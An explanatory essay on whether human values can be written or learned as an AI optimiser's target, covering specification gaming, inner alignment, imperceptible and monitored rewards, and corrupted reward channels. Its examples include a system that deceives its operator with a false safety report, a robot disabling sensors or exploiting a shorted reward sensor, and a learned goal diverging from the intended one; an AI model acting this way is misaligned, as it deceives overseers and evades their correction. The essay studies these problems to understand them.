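# Whether human values can be learned or specified for an optimising AI system

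## The question and the argument behind it

An optimising AI system needs a target, which is a function or ranking that places some results above others, so that it can look for results near the top. A more capable system gets people more of what they want if the target matches it, but can make matters worse if the target doesn't. Since at least 2001, researchers have looked for ways to get human values into such a target, either by writing them down or by having the system learn them from evidence about people. According to one sceptical argument, neither method can fully succeed, because a system can learn only what is knowable, and some of what people care about may not show up in any evidence the system could get.

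### Optimisers and their targets

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some target. A satellite navigation program, for example, compares many routes and returns the fastest or shortest one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser by what happens inside it. It must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies, and it must contain an explicit objective that the search uses to score them. Producing good results isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search among possible caps was done by its designer. The same is true of most image classifiers. A training algorithm searched for network weights that produce few errors, and the finished network turns pictures into labels without doing any search of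 its own.

*The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimising system as one that moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and continues to do so when disturbed. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from the guess x = 1, computes the slope of (x² − 2)², takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the number of steps changes, but the answer is still 1.414. By contrast, changing a variable in a web server in the middle of a request will probably crash it or produce a wrong page.

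These definitions classify a ball rolling into a valley differently, because the ball recovers from a nudge but doesn't search for anything. The search definition suits the problem of values better, because somebody can get a system's target wrong only if the system has an explicit one. The disturbance test still explains why a system with a wrong target is hard to contain. A barrier on the slope stops a rolling ball, but a clever enough robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over.

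A system that follows fixed rules has no target of its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers want a clean floor, but the machine only carries out a procedure that they expect to produce one. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba spreads it round the living room. Fixed rules are adequate where designers can foresee nearly every situation that matters. Nobody can foresee every kitchen and every family, so a robot that cooks dinner has to compare plans that its designers never considered, and it needs a score to compare them. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes what it calls the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. The score may be a utility function, which ranks whole outcomes, or a reward function, which scores the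 steps along the way. A specification is whatever determines the score, whether a written formula or a rule for deriving the score from evidence.

### Why writing the target by hand fails

Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes a talk in which Russell illustrated the difficulty with a domestic robot. The robot is minding hungry children, the fridge is empty, and the family cat is in view. Suppose the designers defined the target as protein plus flavour, minus waiting time. With a full fridge, the top-scoring plan is an ordinary dinner, and the target looks fine. With an empty fridge, cooking the cat scores higher than serving nothing, even though the robot is working correctly, because the formula counts the cat's nutritional value but not the family's attachment to it. The designers can add a rule against cooking the cat, but the robot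 will then choose the next-highest-scoring plan, which may harm something else the family values, such as the children's rabbit.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) traces this sequence of patches and workarounds in a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a more intelligent one to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares objects that the highest-scoring plan would be to manufacture huge numbers of animatronic figures that set off the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designers insist on real humans, the best remaining plan may be to drug them. If they also forbid drugs, it may be to stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly, because each patch rules out one plan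 without changing the quantity the system maximises.

Russell described the general pattern in a 2014 comment that Soares quotes. When a system optimises over n variables but its target depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because the variables compete for resources. Suppose a robot has ten hours a day to divide between cooking, c, and keeping the house safe, s, so that c + s ≤ 10. If the target counts only c, the best plan is c = 10 and s = 0. This is true even if the designers cared about safety, because any hour spent on s is an hour not spent on c. Soares compares this with a theorem of linear programming, that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible region. He offers the theorem only as an intuition, since real targets are rarely linear, and a target with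 diminishing returns would often have a less extreme maximum.

A longer list of variables may not help, because designers may not know which ones to add. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had run on an abstract model containing every feature the humans thought relevant. On physical hardware, it turned the printed circuit tracks, which the humans had never thought of as a variable, into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

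*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that even a designer who had managed to score every criterion would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. It adds that most human values are implicit, so people act on them without being able to state them. These arguments are not proofs. Soares's own argument relies on the thesis that value is fragile, meaning that getting one dimension wrong can destroy nearly all the worth of an outcome, and he assumes that thesis without defending it. The difficulty does not arise in Go or other games with an artificial scoring rule, where designers can write the whole target in a line or two. Russell sees very little chance of a complete and correct specification once systems leave such settings for the real world.

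### Learning the target instead

Nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but engineers can train programs to recognise cats from examples. Soares proposes the same indirect approach for values. Value learning means inferring a system's goal from evidence about people, such as their choices, ratings or words. In the version he sketches, the system builds a model of the world, uses it to predict the outcome of each available action, and takes the action whose outcome is rated best. People supply labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, and a learning rule adjusts the ratings to fit them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that statistical methods may work better than hand-written rules for values, as they did for machine translation.

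The evidence can be much broader than labels. Russell counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and even social structures. The method that has attracted the most formal work is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, a robot that watches someone's mornings can infer that coffee matters to her. In Conn's interview, Russell describes what people ask for as evidence of what they want, "not ground truth". King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a robot that treated his words as a complete target would have ruined him, as happened in the myth.

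Learning values from examples does not remove the problem of omission, because the examples can lack a dimension just as a formula can. Soares imagines a training set of happy people, rated high, and suffering people, rated low, in which nobody thought to include a smiling animatronic. The simplest rule that fits this data may rate the animatronic as highly as a happy person. Somebody also still has to write the learning rule. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) suggests that learning may be the best hope because values seem too complex to program, but raises a puzzle about the learning rule. To judge one final value better than another, a learner seems to need some further standard, and it is unclear where that standard would come from.

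The most demanding form of the proposal is ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines this as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, and then maximising its expected value. The function may depend on the whole history of events. Imitation can at best match human performance, but a system with the right utility function could get people more of what they care about than they could get themselves. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* gives examples of how far this could extend. An ambitious learner could keep pursuing a person's goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow learner would instead learn things such as that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and prefers not to inconvenience others.

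Ambitious value learning also assumes as much computation and data as desired. The learner may even place a human in a simulated environment of any complexity, with fake memories of the life that led there, and observe what the human does. This removes several practical problems. The system does not have to act on a utility function before it has finished learning, or handle circumstances that differ from those it trained on, and it cannot get stuck on a mediocre answer because a better one took too much computation to find. No engineer could meet these conditions, but they isolate what *What is ambitious value learning?* calls the specification problem, which is defining the behaviour we want as opposed to computing it. If a method fails even with unlimited resources, more computation or data will not fix it. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* says it is unclear how anyone would solve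 the ambitious version even with unlimited computing power.

### The argument in five steps

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. An optimiser pursues its target, and may sacrifice whatever the target omits.
2. Somebody must write the target down, or the system must learn it.
3. A system can learn only what is knowable.
4. Some of what people value is not knowable from the evidence available.
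5. So there is a part of the right target that nobody can write and no system can learn.

The cat and the ten-hour day illustrate step 1, where the word "may" matters because an omitted good survives when keeping it doesn't hinder the optimiser, or when it happens to be useful for the target. An incomplete target therefore need not be disastrous, and how much is lost depends on how the good things trade off. Step 2 looks exhaustive, but it understates how far the two routes overlap, as one reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* noticed. Even if a system is instructed to learn from human behaviour, somebody still has to specify what counts as a human and how to infer goals from actions that contradict one another.

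Step 3 may be a truism, depending on how "knowable" and "learnable" are defined. Here, a quantity is knowable if it affects some evidence that the learner could obtain. It is learnable if some procedure gets close to the right answer, or to the right behaviour, given enough evidence. Step 3 would be in doubt if a learner could behave well without ever finding the right answer, and results in formal learning theory bear on whether this is possible.

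The argument depends mostly on step 4. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) supports something like it with an everyday example: he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. If V is everything a person values and S is the part the person manages to communicate, a learner that agrees with the person on all of S may still be wrong about the rest of V. The problem grows with the learner's power. A program that picks the next song needs to be right only about songs, but a system that could reshape the world needs to be right about outcomes that have never occurred.

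Yet de Font-Reaulx does not draw the sceptical conclusion. People infer one another's values all the time from other values, and he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would also prefer a bedroom without scorpions. He proposes that a machine do the same, using the formula

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here V(o) is the total value a person places on an outcome o, and r(o) is the value they place on it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of a further outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The vaccine raises the expected value from −20 to −5, so its impact is 15. Given her view of flu, a learner can predict that she will want the vaccine without having observed her make any choices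 about vaccines.

A value that a person has never displayed may still be knowable, because it follows from values the person has displayed, so the scorpion example alone does not support step 4. But the sum only fills in what people want as a means to something else, and does not supply r(o). De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on the man who exercises to stay healthy, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason for hating pain. If a basic value of that kind has left no trace, there is nothing to infer it from.

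Soares gives a stronger example. A human operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life more comfortable, and report that the friend is safe. The operator believes the report either way. Abandonment may look better to the operator, even though it is plainly worse by what the operator cares about. A learner whose only evidence is the operator's reaction to reports cannot tell whether the operator wants the friend to be safe or just wants to hear that the friend is safe. A learner with more evidence might be able to tell, by asking or by watching what the operator does on discovering such a lie. The strength of step 4 therefore depends on how limited "the evidence available" is. The step is easy to defend for a system that sees a few thousand ratings. For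 it to hold against the ambitious learner, with its simulated lives and fake memories, some values would have to make no difference to anything a person would do or say in any situation. Showing that would take a much better argument than the scorpion or friend example provides.

The move to step 5 also needs some care, because steps 3 and 4 concern learning and the conclusion covers writing as well. Writing values by hand doesn't generally supply what the system failed to learn, because if a person knows a value well enough to write it down, the text is itself evidence, and a learner that can read it can learn from it. The exception is that a programmer might, by luck, write the right formula for a value that nobody can detect, though nobody could tell that the formula was right.

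### The rejoinder, and three questions it runs together

The usual reply to this argument is that a sufficiently intelligent learner would work out what people value. A machine able to outwit its makers could surely understand that nobody wants to eat the cat. One commenter on *Learning values versus learning knowledge* argues that anyone who assumes an AI could use language well enough to talk its way out of confinement must let opponents assume that it could understand instructions equally well. How far the reply succeeds depends on whether intelligence can make up for missing evidence or only for poor use of the available evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds a problem of timing, since it takes a powerful AI to learn human values, but those values must already be known to make a powerful AI ethical.

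People debating this often repeat the same arguments because they confuse three questions. Can anyone, or any system, know what people value? Can engineers make those values a system's target? And will the system then act on them?

Soares uses an example from evolution to distinguish understanding a goal from having it. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. Learning this does not change people's preferences or convince them that contraception is wrong. A machine could likewise understand human values perfectly and use that knowledge to make predictions, while still pursuing the target its designers wrote.

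*Learning values versus learning knowledge* illustrates the same separation with chocolate bars. An AI that deals with people will form an accurate concept of a chocolate bar because this helps it understand requests. Suppose its designers tell it to create chocolate bars and leave the definition partly open for it to learn. A loose definition makes the task easier, so the system has a reason to adopt one that counts almost any collection of atoms, and to keep the accurate concept for talking to people. Commenters objected that the example is rigged, because it needs a design that separates the goal from the knowledge the system keeps updating, and they saw no reason to build a system that way. The reply was that connecting the two is not enough, because the words in the goal still have to come to mean what the designers meant, and someone has to write the initial goal before the system understands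 any language. Neither side offered a worked design. The example shows that a system can know a concept and pursue a distorted version of it, but not how common such systems would be.

Even if designers specify the right objective, the trained system may not act on it. Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. The designers choose the objective that training rewards, but the network may end up pursuing a different one that scored equally well during training. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may navigate just as skilfully but head for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the fit between the training objective and what the designers intended outer alignment, and the fit between the training objective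 and the one the network pursues inner alignment. A system that pursues the right objective can also be bad at achieving it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of human wellbeing, which is hard to promote because what raises it in the short term often lowers it in the long term, people adapt quickly to improvements, and even they forecast it poorly.

The five steps concern knowing human values and putting them into a system. They assume that the system will then act on them, since step 1 supposes that the optimiser pursues the target it has. Even if step 5 were false, the agent in the maze could still run after red objects. A network that pursued its training objective perfectly would still cook the cat if the objective had no term for the cat.

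## Whether only knowable quantities can be learned

Step 3 of the argument, that a system can learn only what is knowable, can be read as three different claims. The first is that a system can learn nothing about a quantity that leaves no trace in any evidence. The second is that it cannot learn about anything it does not observe directly. The third, which goes furthest, is that nobody can specify what nobody can learn, so a value whose fulfilment will always stay hidden cannot be part of a target at all. The first claim is true and easy to prove. The other two are false, and the sceptical argument looks stronger than it is when they are treated as being as certain as the first.

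### A quantity that leaves no trace

Suppose two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, give the same probability to every piece of evidence a learner could ever collect. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence e multiplies the odds of h₁ against h₂ by P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂). That ratio is always 1, so the learner's prior odds never change. Evidence here includes indirect evidence. If a sealed envelope holds a copy of a published letter, its contents are knowable even if nobody ever opens it.

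A learner that never finds the right answer may still behave well, so the proof does not show how much reward it loses through ignorance. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a small example in which the loss is large. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The agent normally sees each reward as it arrives, but Kosoy lets the reward depend on a hidden state of the world. The example has a starting state with reward ½, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and the agent has two actions, a₊ and a₋. Under one hypothesis a₊ always leads to the good state and a₋ to the bad one, and under the other the effects are swapped. The agent receives the same observation whatever it does. Every mistake is reversible, because the right action leads to the good state from any state.

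Suppose the agent starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. If it takes a₊ with probability p, its expected reward is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. No observation changes the odds, so every policy (a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has seen so far) has an expected reward of ½ at every step. An agent that knew the right hypothesis would get 1 a step, so the regret, the gap between the two, stays at ½ a step for ever. In a learnable problem, the regret per step shrinks towards zero as evidence comes in.

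The example works because the agent gets no evidence and the two hypotheses call for different actions. If a third action led to the good state under both hypotheses, the agent could take it every time and lose nothing, without ever learning what the other two do. An unequal prior also helps, but less reliably. An agent that gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis favouring a₊ can expect 0.9 per step from always taking it. If that hypothesis is false, the agent will get 0 per step for ever and never see evidence of its mistake.

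Kosoy shows that replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it, which the agent can always calculate, does not fix the problem. It leaves each policy's expected total unchanged but conceals the regret. For example, if a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its value, with γ = 0.9, an informed agent can expect a total of ½ + γ/(1 − γ) = 9.5. If the designers score the informed agent by the ignorant agent's expectation, which is ½ at every step, its total is ½ × 1/(1 − γ) = 5, the same as the ignorant agent's. The calculated regret is then zero, although the ignorant agent still has a one in two chance of being in the bad state.

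Kosoy compares such a reward to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition have no observable effects. If some human values were like this, no amount of data or intelligence would help a system serve them better than it could from its prior alone.

### Measuring a reward without watching it arrive

Most things people care about have observable effects, even if the people who care about them never see those effects. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but somebody could travel there and find out how the people she wants to help are doing. Her reward is imperceptible to her but still observable, because an experiment could provide evidence about it.

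A stricter version of Alice's wish, to have saved one particular child, would be harder to check. Even by visiting, she may not be able to find out whether that child would have died without a mosquito net. Comparing villages with and without nets can still show how many lives the nets save on average, which is what she needs to know to decide whether to donate.

Kosoy turns the distinction between imperceptible and unobservable rewards into a definition. In the two-action world, the rewards belonged to states that were only labels in a model, with no observable difference between them. She proposes attaching rewards instead to "instrumental states", which give the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under each policy it might follow. If two situations have the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. An instrumental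 reward function assigns a number to each of these states, and it must be affine and continuous.

A sealed box with two levers and a lamp illustrates the affine condition. If the agent may pull only one lever, once, the instrumental state is a pair of numbers: x, the chance that the lamp lights if the agent pulls the left lever, and y, the chance that it lights if the agent pulls the right one. A reward function R is affine if the reward of a mixture is the weighted average of the rewards of its parts:

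R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1 − p)R(θ′).

Here θ and θ′ are two instrumental states and p is the chance of being in the first. The function R = (x + y)/2 passes the test, but R = xy fails. The second function gives ¼ to a box whose lamp lights half the time with either lever, but it gives an average of ½ if a coin toss decides between a box that always lights and a box that never does. An observer cannot tell these two arrangements apart from a single pull, so a reward that separates them again depends on something unobservable.

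Continuity means that differences in the very distant future can make only a very small difference to the reward. It rules out a reward of 1 for a lamp that burns for ever and 0 for a lamp that ever goes out. No shorter test can distinguish a lamp that fails after a billion years from one that never fails, but their rewards would differ by 1. An observer could see a lamp go out, but could never confirm that it will burn for ever.

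Kosoy's Theorem 1 shows that these conditions pick out the rewards that an agent can measure. Take any instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1. There is an experiment that is certain to end, and a rule r that scores what the agent saw during it with a number between −2 and 2, such that

R(μ) = E[r(h)].

Here μ is the instrumental state at the start of the experiment and h is the record of what happened. The average score over possible runs equals the true reward, so the score is an unbiased estimate of that reward. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, with any bounded scoring rule, defines an instrumental reward function. For R = (x + y)/2, the experiment is to toss a coin, pull the left lever on heads or the right lever on tails, and score 1 if the lamp lights. The expected score is ½x + ½y, which equals R.

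Under the theorem, a single run of a measurement can still be far from the true value, and it may spoil the thing it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an AI that wants paperclips, with a closed box full of scrap metal. Levers on the outside control machinery that can shape the metal, and mice inside cause damage. Clippy can open a shutter and look in, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin whatever it has made. By trying the levers and occasionally opening the shutter, Clippy can find out which movements produce paperclips. To keep any paperclips, though, it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time. Clippy can therefore learn to make paperclips that it mostly doesn't see, so the claim that a system can't learn what it doesn't directly observe is false.

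Kosoy's second theorem concerns whether an agent can run such experiments and still do well. It covers worlds with finitely many states, where the agent sees which state it is in but may not know what that state means. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it tests one. The theorem gives an upper bound on the average regret per step under the agent's prior. As γ approaches 1, so that the agent gives increasing weight to the future, the bound falls to zero in proportion to the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). The bound is higher if the experiments take longer or if the class of possible reward functions is richer.

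The comparable limit for visible rewards has a square root instead of a cube root, so it falls faster as 1 − γ shrinks. Ignoring logarithms and constants, making 1 − γ a thousand times smaller divides the cube root by 10 and the square root by about 32. In this analysis, imperceptible rewards therefore slow learning but don't prevent it.

The guarantee depends on the experiments having a bounded expected length and on there being no traps. Kosoy writes the no-traps condition as τ < ∞, where τ is roughly the most total reward an agent could lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. A trap is a state in which the loss continues forever, so an agent with an unlimited future can lose an unlimited amount. For example, a robot that learns about a staircase by falling down it and breaking can't use what it learned. Real environments have many traps, so the guarantee does not cover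 them.

### A supervisor who is sometimes away

Robots in homes and workplaces face a more ordinary version of the problem, because nobody is there to rate everything they do. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a monitor to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. The environment produces a reward after every action, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor may be a person, a sensor or a machine with a switch, and the agent's actions can affect it.

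Their example is a household robot that spills water. The robot gets negative feedback if its owner is at home and none if the owner is out, but the spill is equally unwelcome in both cases. The robot should not conclude that spilling is harmless in an empty house, or that it can avoid bad rewards by breaking the sensors.

The results depend heavily on how the agent treats a missing reward. Parisi and colleagues compared five learning rules on three versions of a small grid, in which the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Two versions also contained cells with a penalty of 10, and the agent lost 0.2 for each step it was monitored. An agent that counted missing rewards as 0 walked across the penalty cells unmonitored, as if this removed the penalty. An agent that ignored every step with a missing reward learned how to reach the goal only while monitored. The rule that succeeded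 in all three versions kept a running average of the rewards the agent had seen for each action in each cell, and used that average whenever a reward was missing.

They also prove that some algorithm converges to an optimal policy in every such problem that meets four conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, every reward must be visible under some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing. Under these conditions, a robot can use what it learned while the owner was home to behave properly when the house is empty. The main drawback is slower learning. In the grid experiments with noisy rewards, an agent that always saw its rewards learned up to twice as fast as one that did not.

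The time needed to learn depends on how often the monitor shows the reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on the number of steps for which their algorithm can do noticeably worse than its goal. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so halving ρ doubles the limit. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can avoid essentially this dependence on ρ.

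Kosoy's two-action world helps to explain the 1/ρ. Suppose the agent has a third action that earns nothing but has a 5 per cent chance of revealing which hypothesis is right. It will need 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average, and so will lose 20 units of reward compared with an informed agent. Without the third action it would lose 500 units in a thousand steps and go on losing. Even a very small chance of learning the right hypothesis stops the regret from growing for ever, though if the chance is small enough, the agent could need longer than any real project lasts.

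The requirement that every reward be visible somewhere is too strict for most real tasks. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot that nobody ever monitors while it waters the plants, but that somebody does monitor while it washes the dishes. A learner that stores a separate value for each situation would have no value for a spill beside the plants. A learner that generalises might infer from the kitchen that spills are bad everywhere. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) addresses this problem with function approximation, which estimates values for unfamiliar situations from similar familiar ones. These estimates can be wrong if the situations are less similar than the learner assumes. For example, if the owner doesn't mind water on the terrace and nobody ever monitors the robot there, it will keep mopping the terrace and never learn that this is pointless.

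### A signal that may be wrong

A truthful monitor may report no reward, but any reward it reports is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent sees there. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot's task is to maximise the true reward, although it sees only the readings.

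Their no-free-lunch theorem says that this is hopeless without some assumption about the corruption. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must allow for every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. Let a policy collect a total true reward of G over t steps, in a world where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. The agent must also allow for a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is such that the readings stay the same. Since the agent sees the same things there, it does the same things, and collects t − G. The best possible total in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and

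(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is no smaller than (M − m)/2. But M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world, and the argument applies to whichever world makes that figure largest. Hence no policy's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst policy.

The readings alone therefore give the robot no reason to leave the shower. It may suspect that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading may be the false one. The theorem is an instance of the claim about traces, because when any reading is compatible with any true reward, the true reward does not affect the evidence.

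Everitt and colleagues then look for assumptions that would help. They show that it is not enough to assume that only a few states have false readings and that good states are plentiful, by constructing cases in which an agent that tries to infer and maximise the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. This happens because the agent in ordinary reinforcement learning gets a reading for a state only while it is in that state, so the robot's only reading for the shower comes from a wet sensor.

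"Decoupled" feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose at most q states give false readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a world without traps, an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can check each one either from a state it knows gives true readings or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, for example, five states are enough, because at least three of the five readings must be right and the agent can go by the majority.

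They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet this condition if anything is corrupt. Learning from stories about human life could realistically meet it, as could careful human evaluations in a laboratory. The result also applies to Soares's operator, who hears from the system that a friend is safe. If the system's reports are the only evidence, the operator is in the same position as the robot in the shower. A phone call from the friend would provide a second source.

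The proof treats corruption as a fault in the agent's sensors that affects everything the agent learns in certain places and nothing elsewhere. It doesn't cover evaluators who all make the same mistake, since a majority vote would then confirm the mistake. Systematic human error also causes a problem when a system learns from people's behaviour, because the same behaviour can fit many different values.

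### Values whose fulfilment stays unknown

Some rewards may stay hidden however many sources the agent consults. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is hopeless if the monitor never shows any reward. Kazemipour and colleagues study problems in which some rewards are visible and others never are. They call these problems unsolvable, because an agent can't learn to choose the best action if it can never find out how good that action is. But they still define a reasonable way to act. Among all the worlds it cannot tell apart, the agent picks the one where every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, and follows the best policy for that world.

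In one illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. It tries left often enough to become confident that it will not see the result, then assumes the worst and takes the gold.

An algorithm has to be designed to do this, because the usual method of exploration gives a bonus to actions whose rewards the agent has rarely seen. An agent using it would keep trying to observe a permanently hidden reward forever. *Beyond Optimism* also warns that optimistic exploration can produce poor behaviour when some rewards are unobservable. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm alternates between episodes in which the agent looks for rewards it has not yet seen and episodes in which it maximises reward while assuming the worst about those still unseen. It beat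 the best earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and matched it on the other five.

In a separate test on a grid with permanently hidden rewards, the agent learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure. But the hidden cells were worth −10, the lowest possible value, so the pessimistic guess was correct. The test shows that an agent can act on such a guess, but doesn't measure how much reward it loses by being pessimistic when the hidden reward is good.

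That cost is easy to calculate with the rewards from the same grid, where the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that the treasure is on the left. Going left is then worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10,

which is more than 0.1 when q is above about 0.92. An agent that maximises expected reward would go left if it were 95 per cent confident, but the pessimistic agent never would. In Kosoy's two-action world, pessimism gives no guidance at all, because the worst case is the same for both actions. A prior can break the tie.

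An unlearnable quantity can therefore still guide action. It can also be part of a precise specification. In the two-action world, for example, the agent knows the whole reward function, including that the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. The only thing it doesn't know is which action leads to which state. The claim that nobody can specify what nobody can learn fails to distinguish a value from its fulfilment.

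People have values of this kind too. Suppose a woman pays to have her name engraved on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. A technician might leave her name off, or remove the plaque just before launch, without her or anyone else ever finding out. That would still go against what she wanted, because she paid for her name to be on the spacecraft, not for the belief that it was there. A target for her is easy to write down. It is 1 if the craft carries her name and 0 if it doesn't.

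This target also affects what she should do. Suppose she values having her name on the craft at £1,000. One engraver has done 99 per cent of such jobs correctly, and a cheaper one has done 80 per cent correctly. Hiring the more reliable engraver raises the expected value from £800 to £990, so it is worth up to £190 extra to her. She can learn the engravers' records from jobs that somebody inspected, and use them to form her prior about the job that nobody will inspect. There is no comparable evidence about the Flying Spaghetti Monster, so any prior about it is arbitrary. An AI system acting for her could use the same calculation. If its target were her satisfaction instead, a convincing photograph of the plaque would meet that target as well as the plaque itself.

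She knows what she wants and is uncertain only about the plaque. A system could learn what she wants by asking her, even though neither of them will ever know whether she got it. The example therefore doesn't support step 4 of the sceptical argument, which needs the value itself to be hidden. It assumes that the system understands "her name is on the craft" as she does. Connecting the terms in which a person values things with the system's own model of the world is a separate problem.

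Events after an agent's destruction raise a similar difficulty. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. If the robot is destroyed, it will never learn whether the client survived. One way to represent this is to have the robot receive the same blank observation for ever after its destruction. But then every way of being destroyed leads to the same instrumental state, so all of them must have the same reward, c.

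Suppose the client's survival is worth 100 and the robot's own survival is worth 20. In one attack, stepping in saves the client, so it is worth 100, compared with 20 for standing aside. In another, a second gunman will kill the client anyway, so stepping in is worth 0 and standing aside is still worth 20. The robot acts correctly in the first attack only if c is above 20, and in the second only if c is below 20. The robot's values are coherent, but no instrumental reward function of this kind can express them.

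Kosoy considers several ways round this. The robot might model itself as a ghost that still sees the world after the robot's destruction but can't affect it. Different outcomes for the client would then count as different instrumental states, but she thinks this approach is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. Alternatively, designers could give up on learnability and ask only that the robot choose the best policy according to its prior. This allows rewards for unobservable states, so the robot can prefer destruction that saves the client to destruction that doesn't. However, this approach doesn't guarantee how well the robot will do in any particular world, and finding the best policy would take an impractical amount of computation. The regret bound can't help in either case, because destruction is a trap.

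Kosoy has more hope for an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor who knows where the traps are. Such an agent learns to act as well as the advisor's beliefs allow, including in situations the advisor could not have handled alone. She thinks it plausible that this approach would give a regret bound covering self-sacrifice, but leaves the proof to future work.

An advisor can know things about the robot's destruction that the robot cannot, because anyone who survives the attack can check on the client. Designers with records of many attacks can learn how often stepping in front of the bullet works and build that figure into the next robot's prior. That robot will then act on the figure without ever seeing the result.

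## When the same behaviour fits many different values

Inferring people's values from their behaviour is harder than being told them, because different values can lead to the same behaviour. A value is identifiable from a kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would determine it uniquely. If a value is not identifiable, collecting more evidence of the same kind will not resolve the ambiguity.

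### More data and better data

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 8 times in 10. An observer who wants to know how often she picks tea in the long run just needs more data. The standard error of the 80 per cent estimate is about 13 percentage points after ten choices and a little over 1 point after a thousand. To learn how much she likes tea, the observer also needs a model of how her choices depend on her preferences.

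The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to pick the better option but sometimes pick a worse one. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(βV), where V is its value and β is a number that is higher for more reliable choosers. The odds of tea against coffee are then

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(β(V_tea − V_coffee)).

Her odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so if β = 1, tea is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than coffee.

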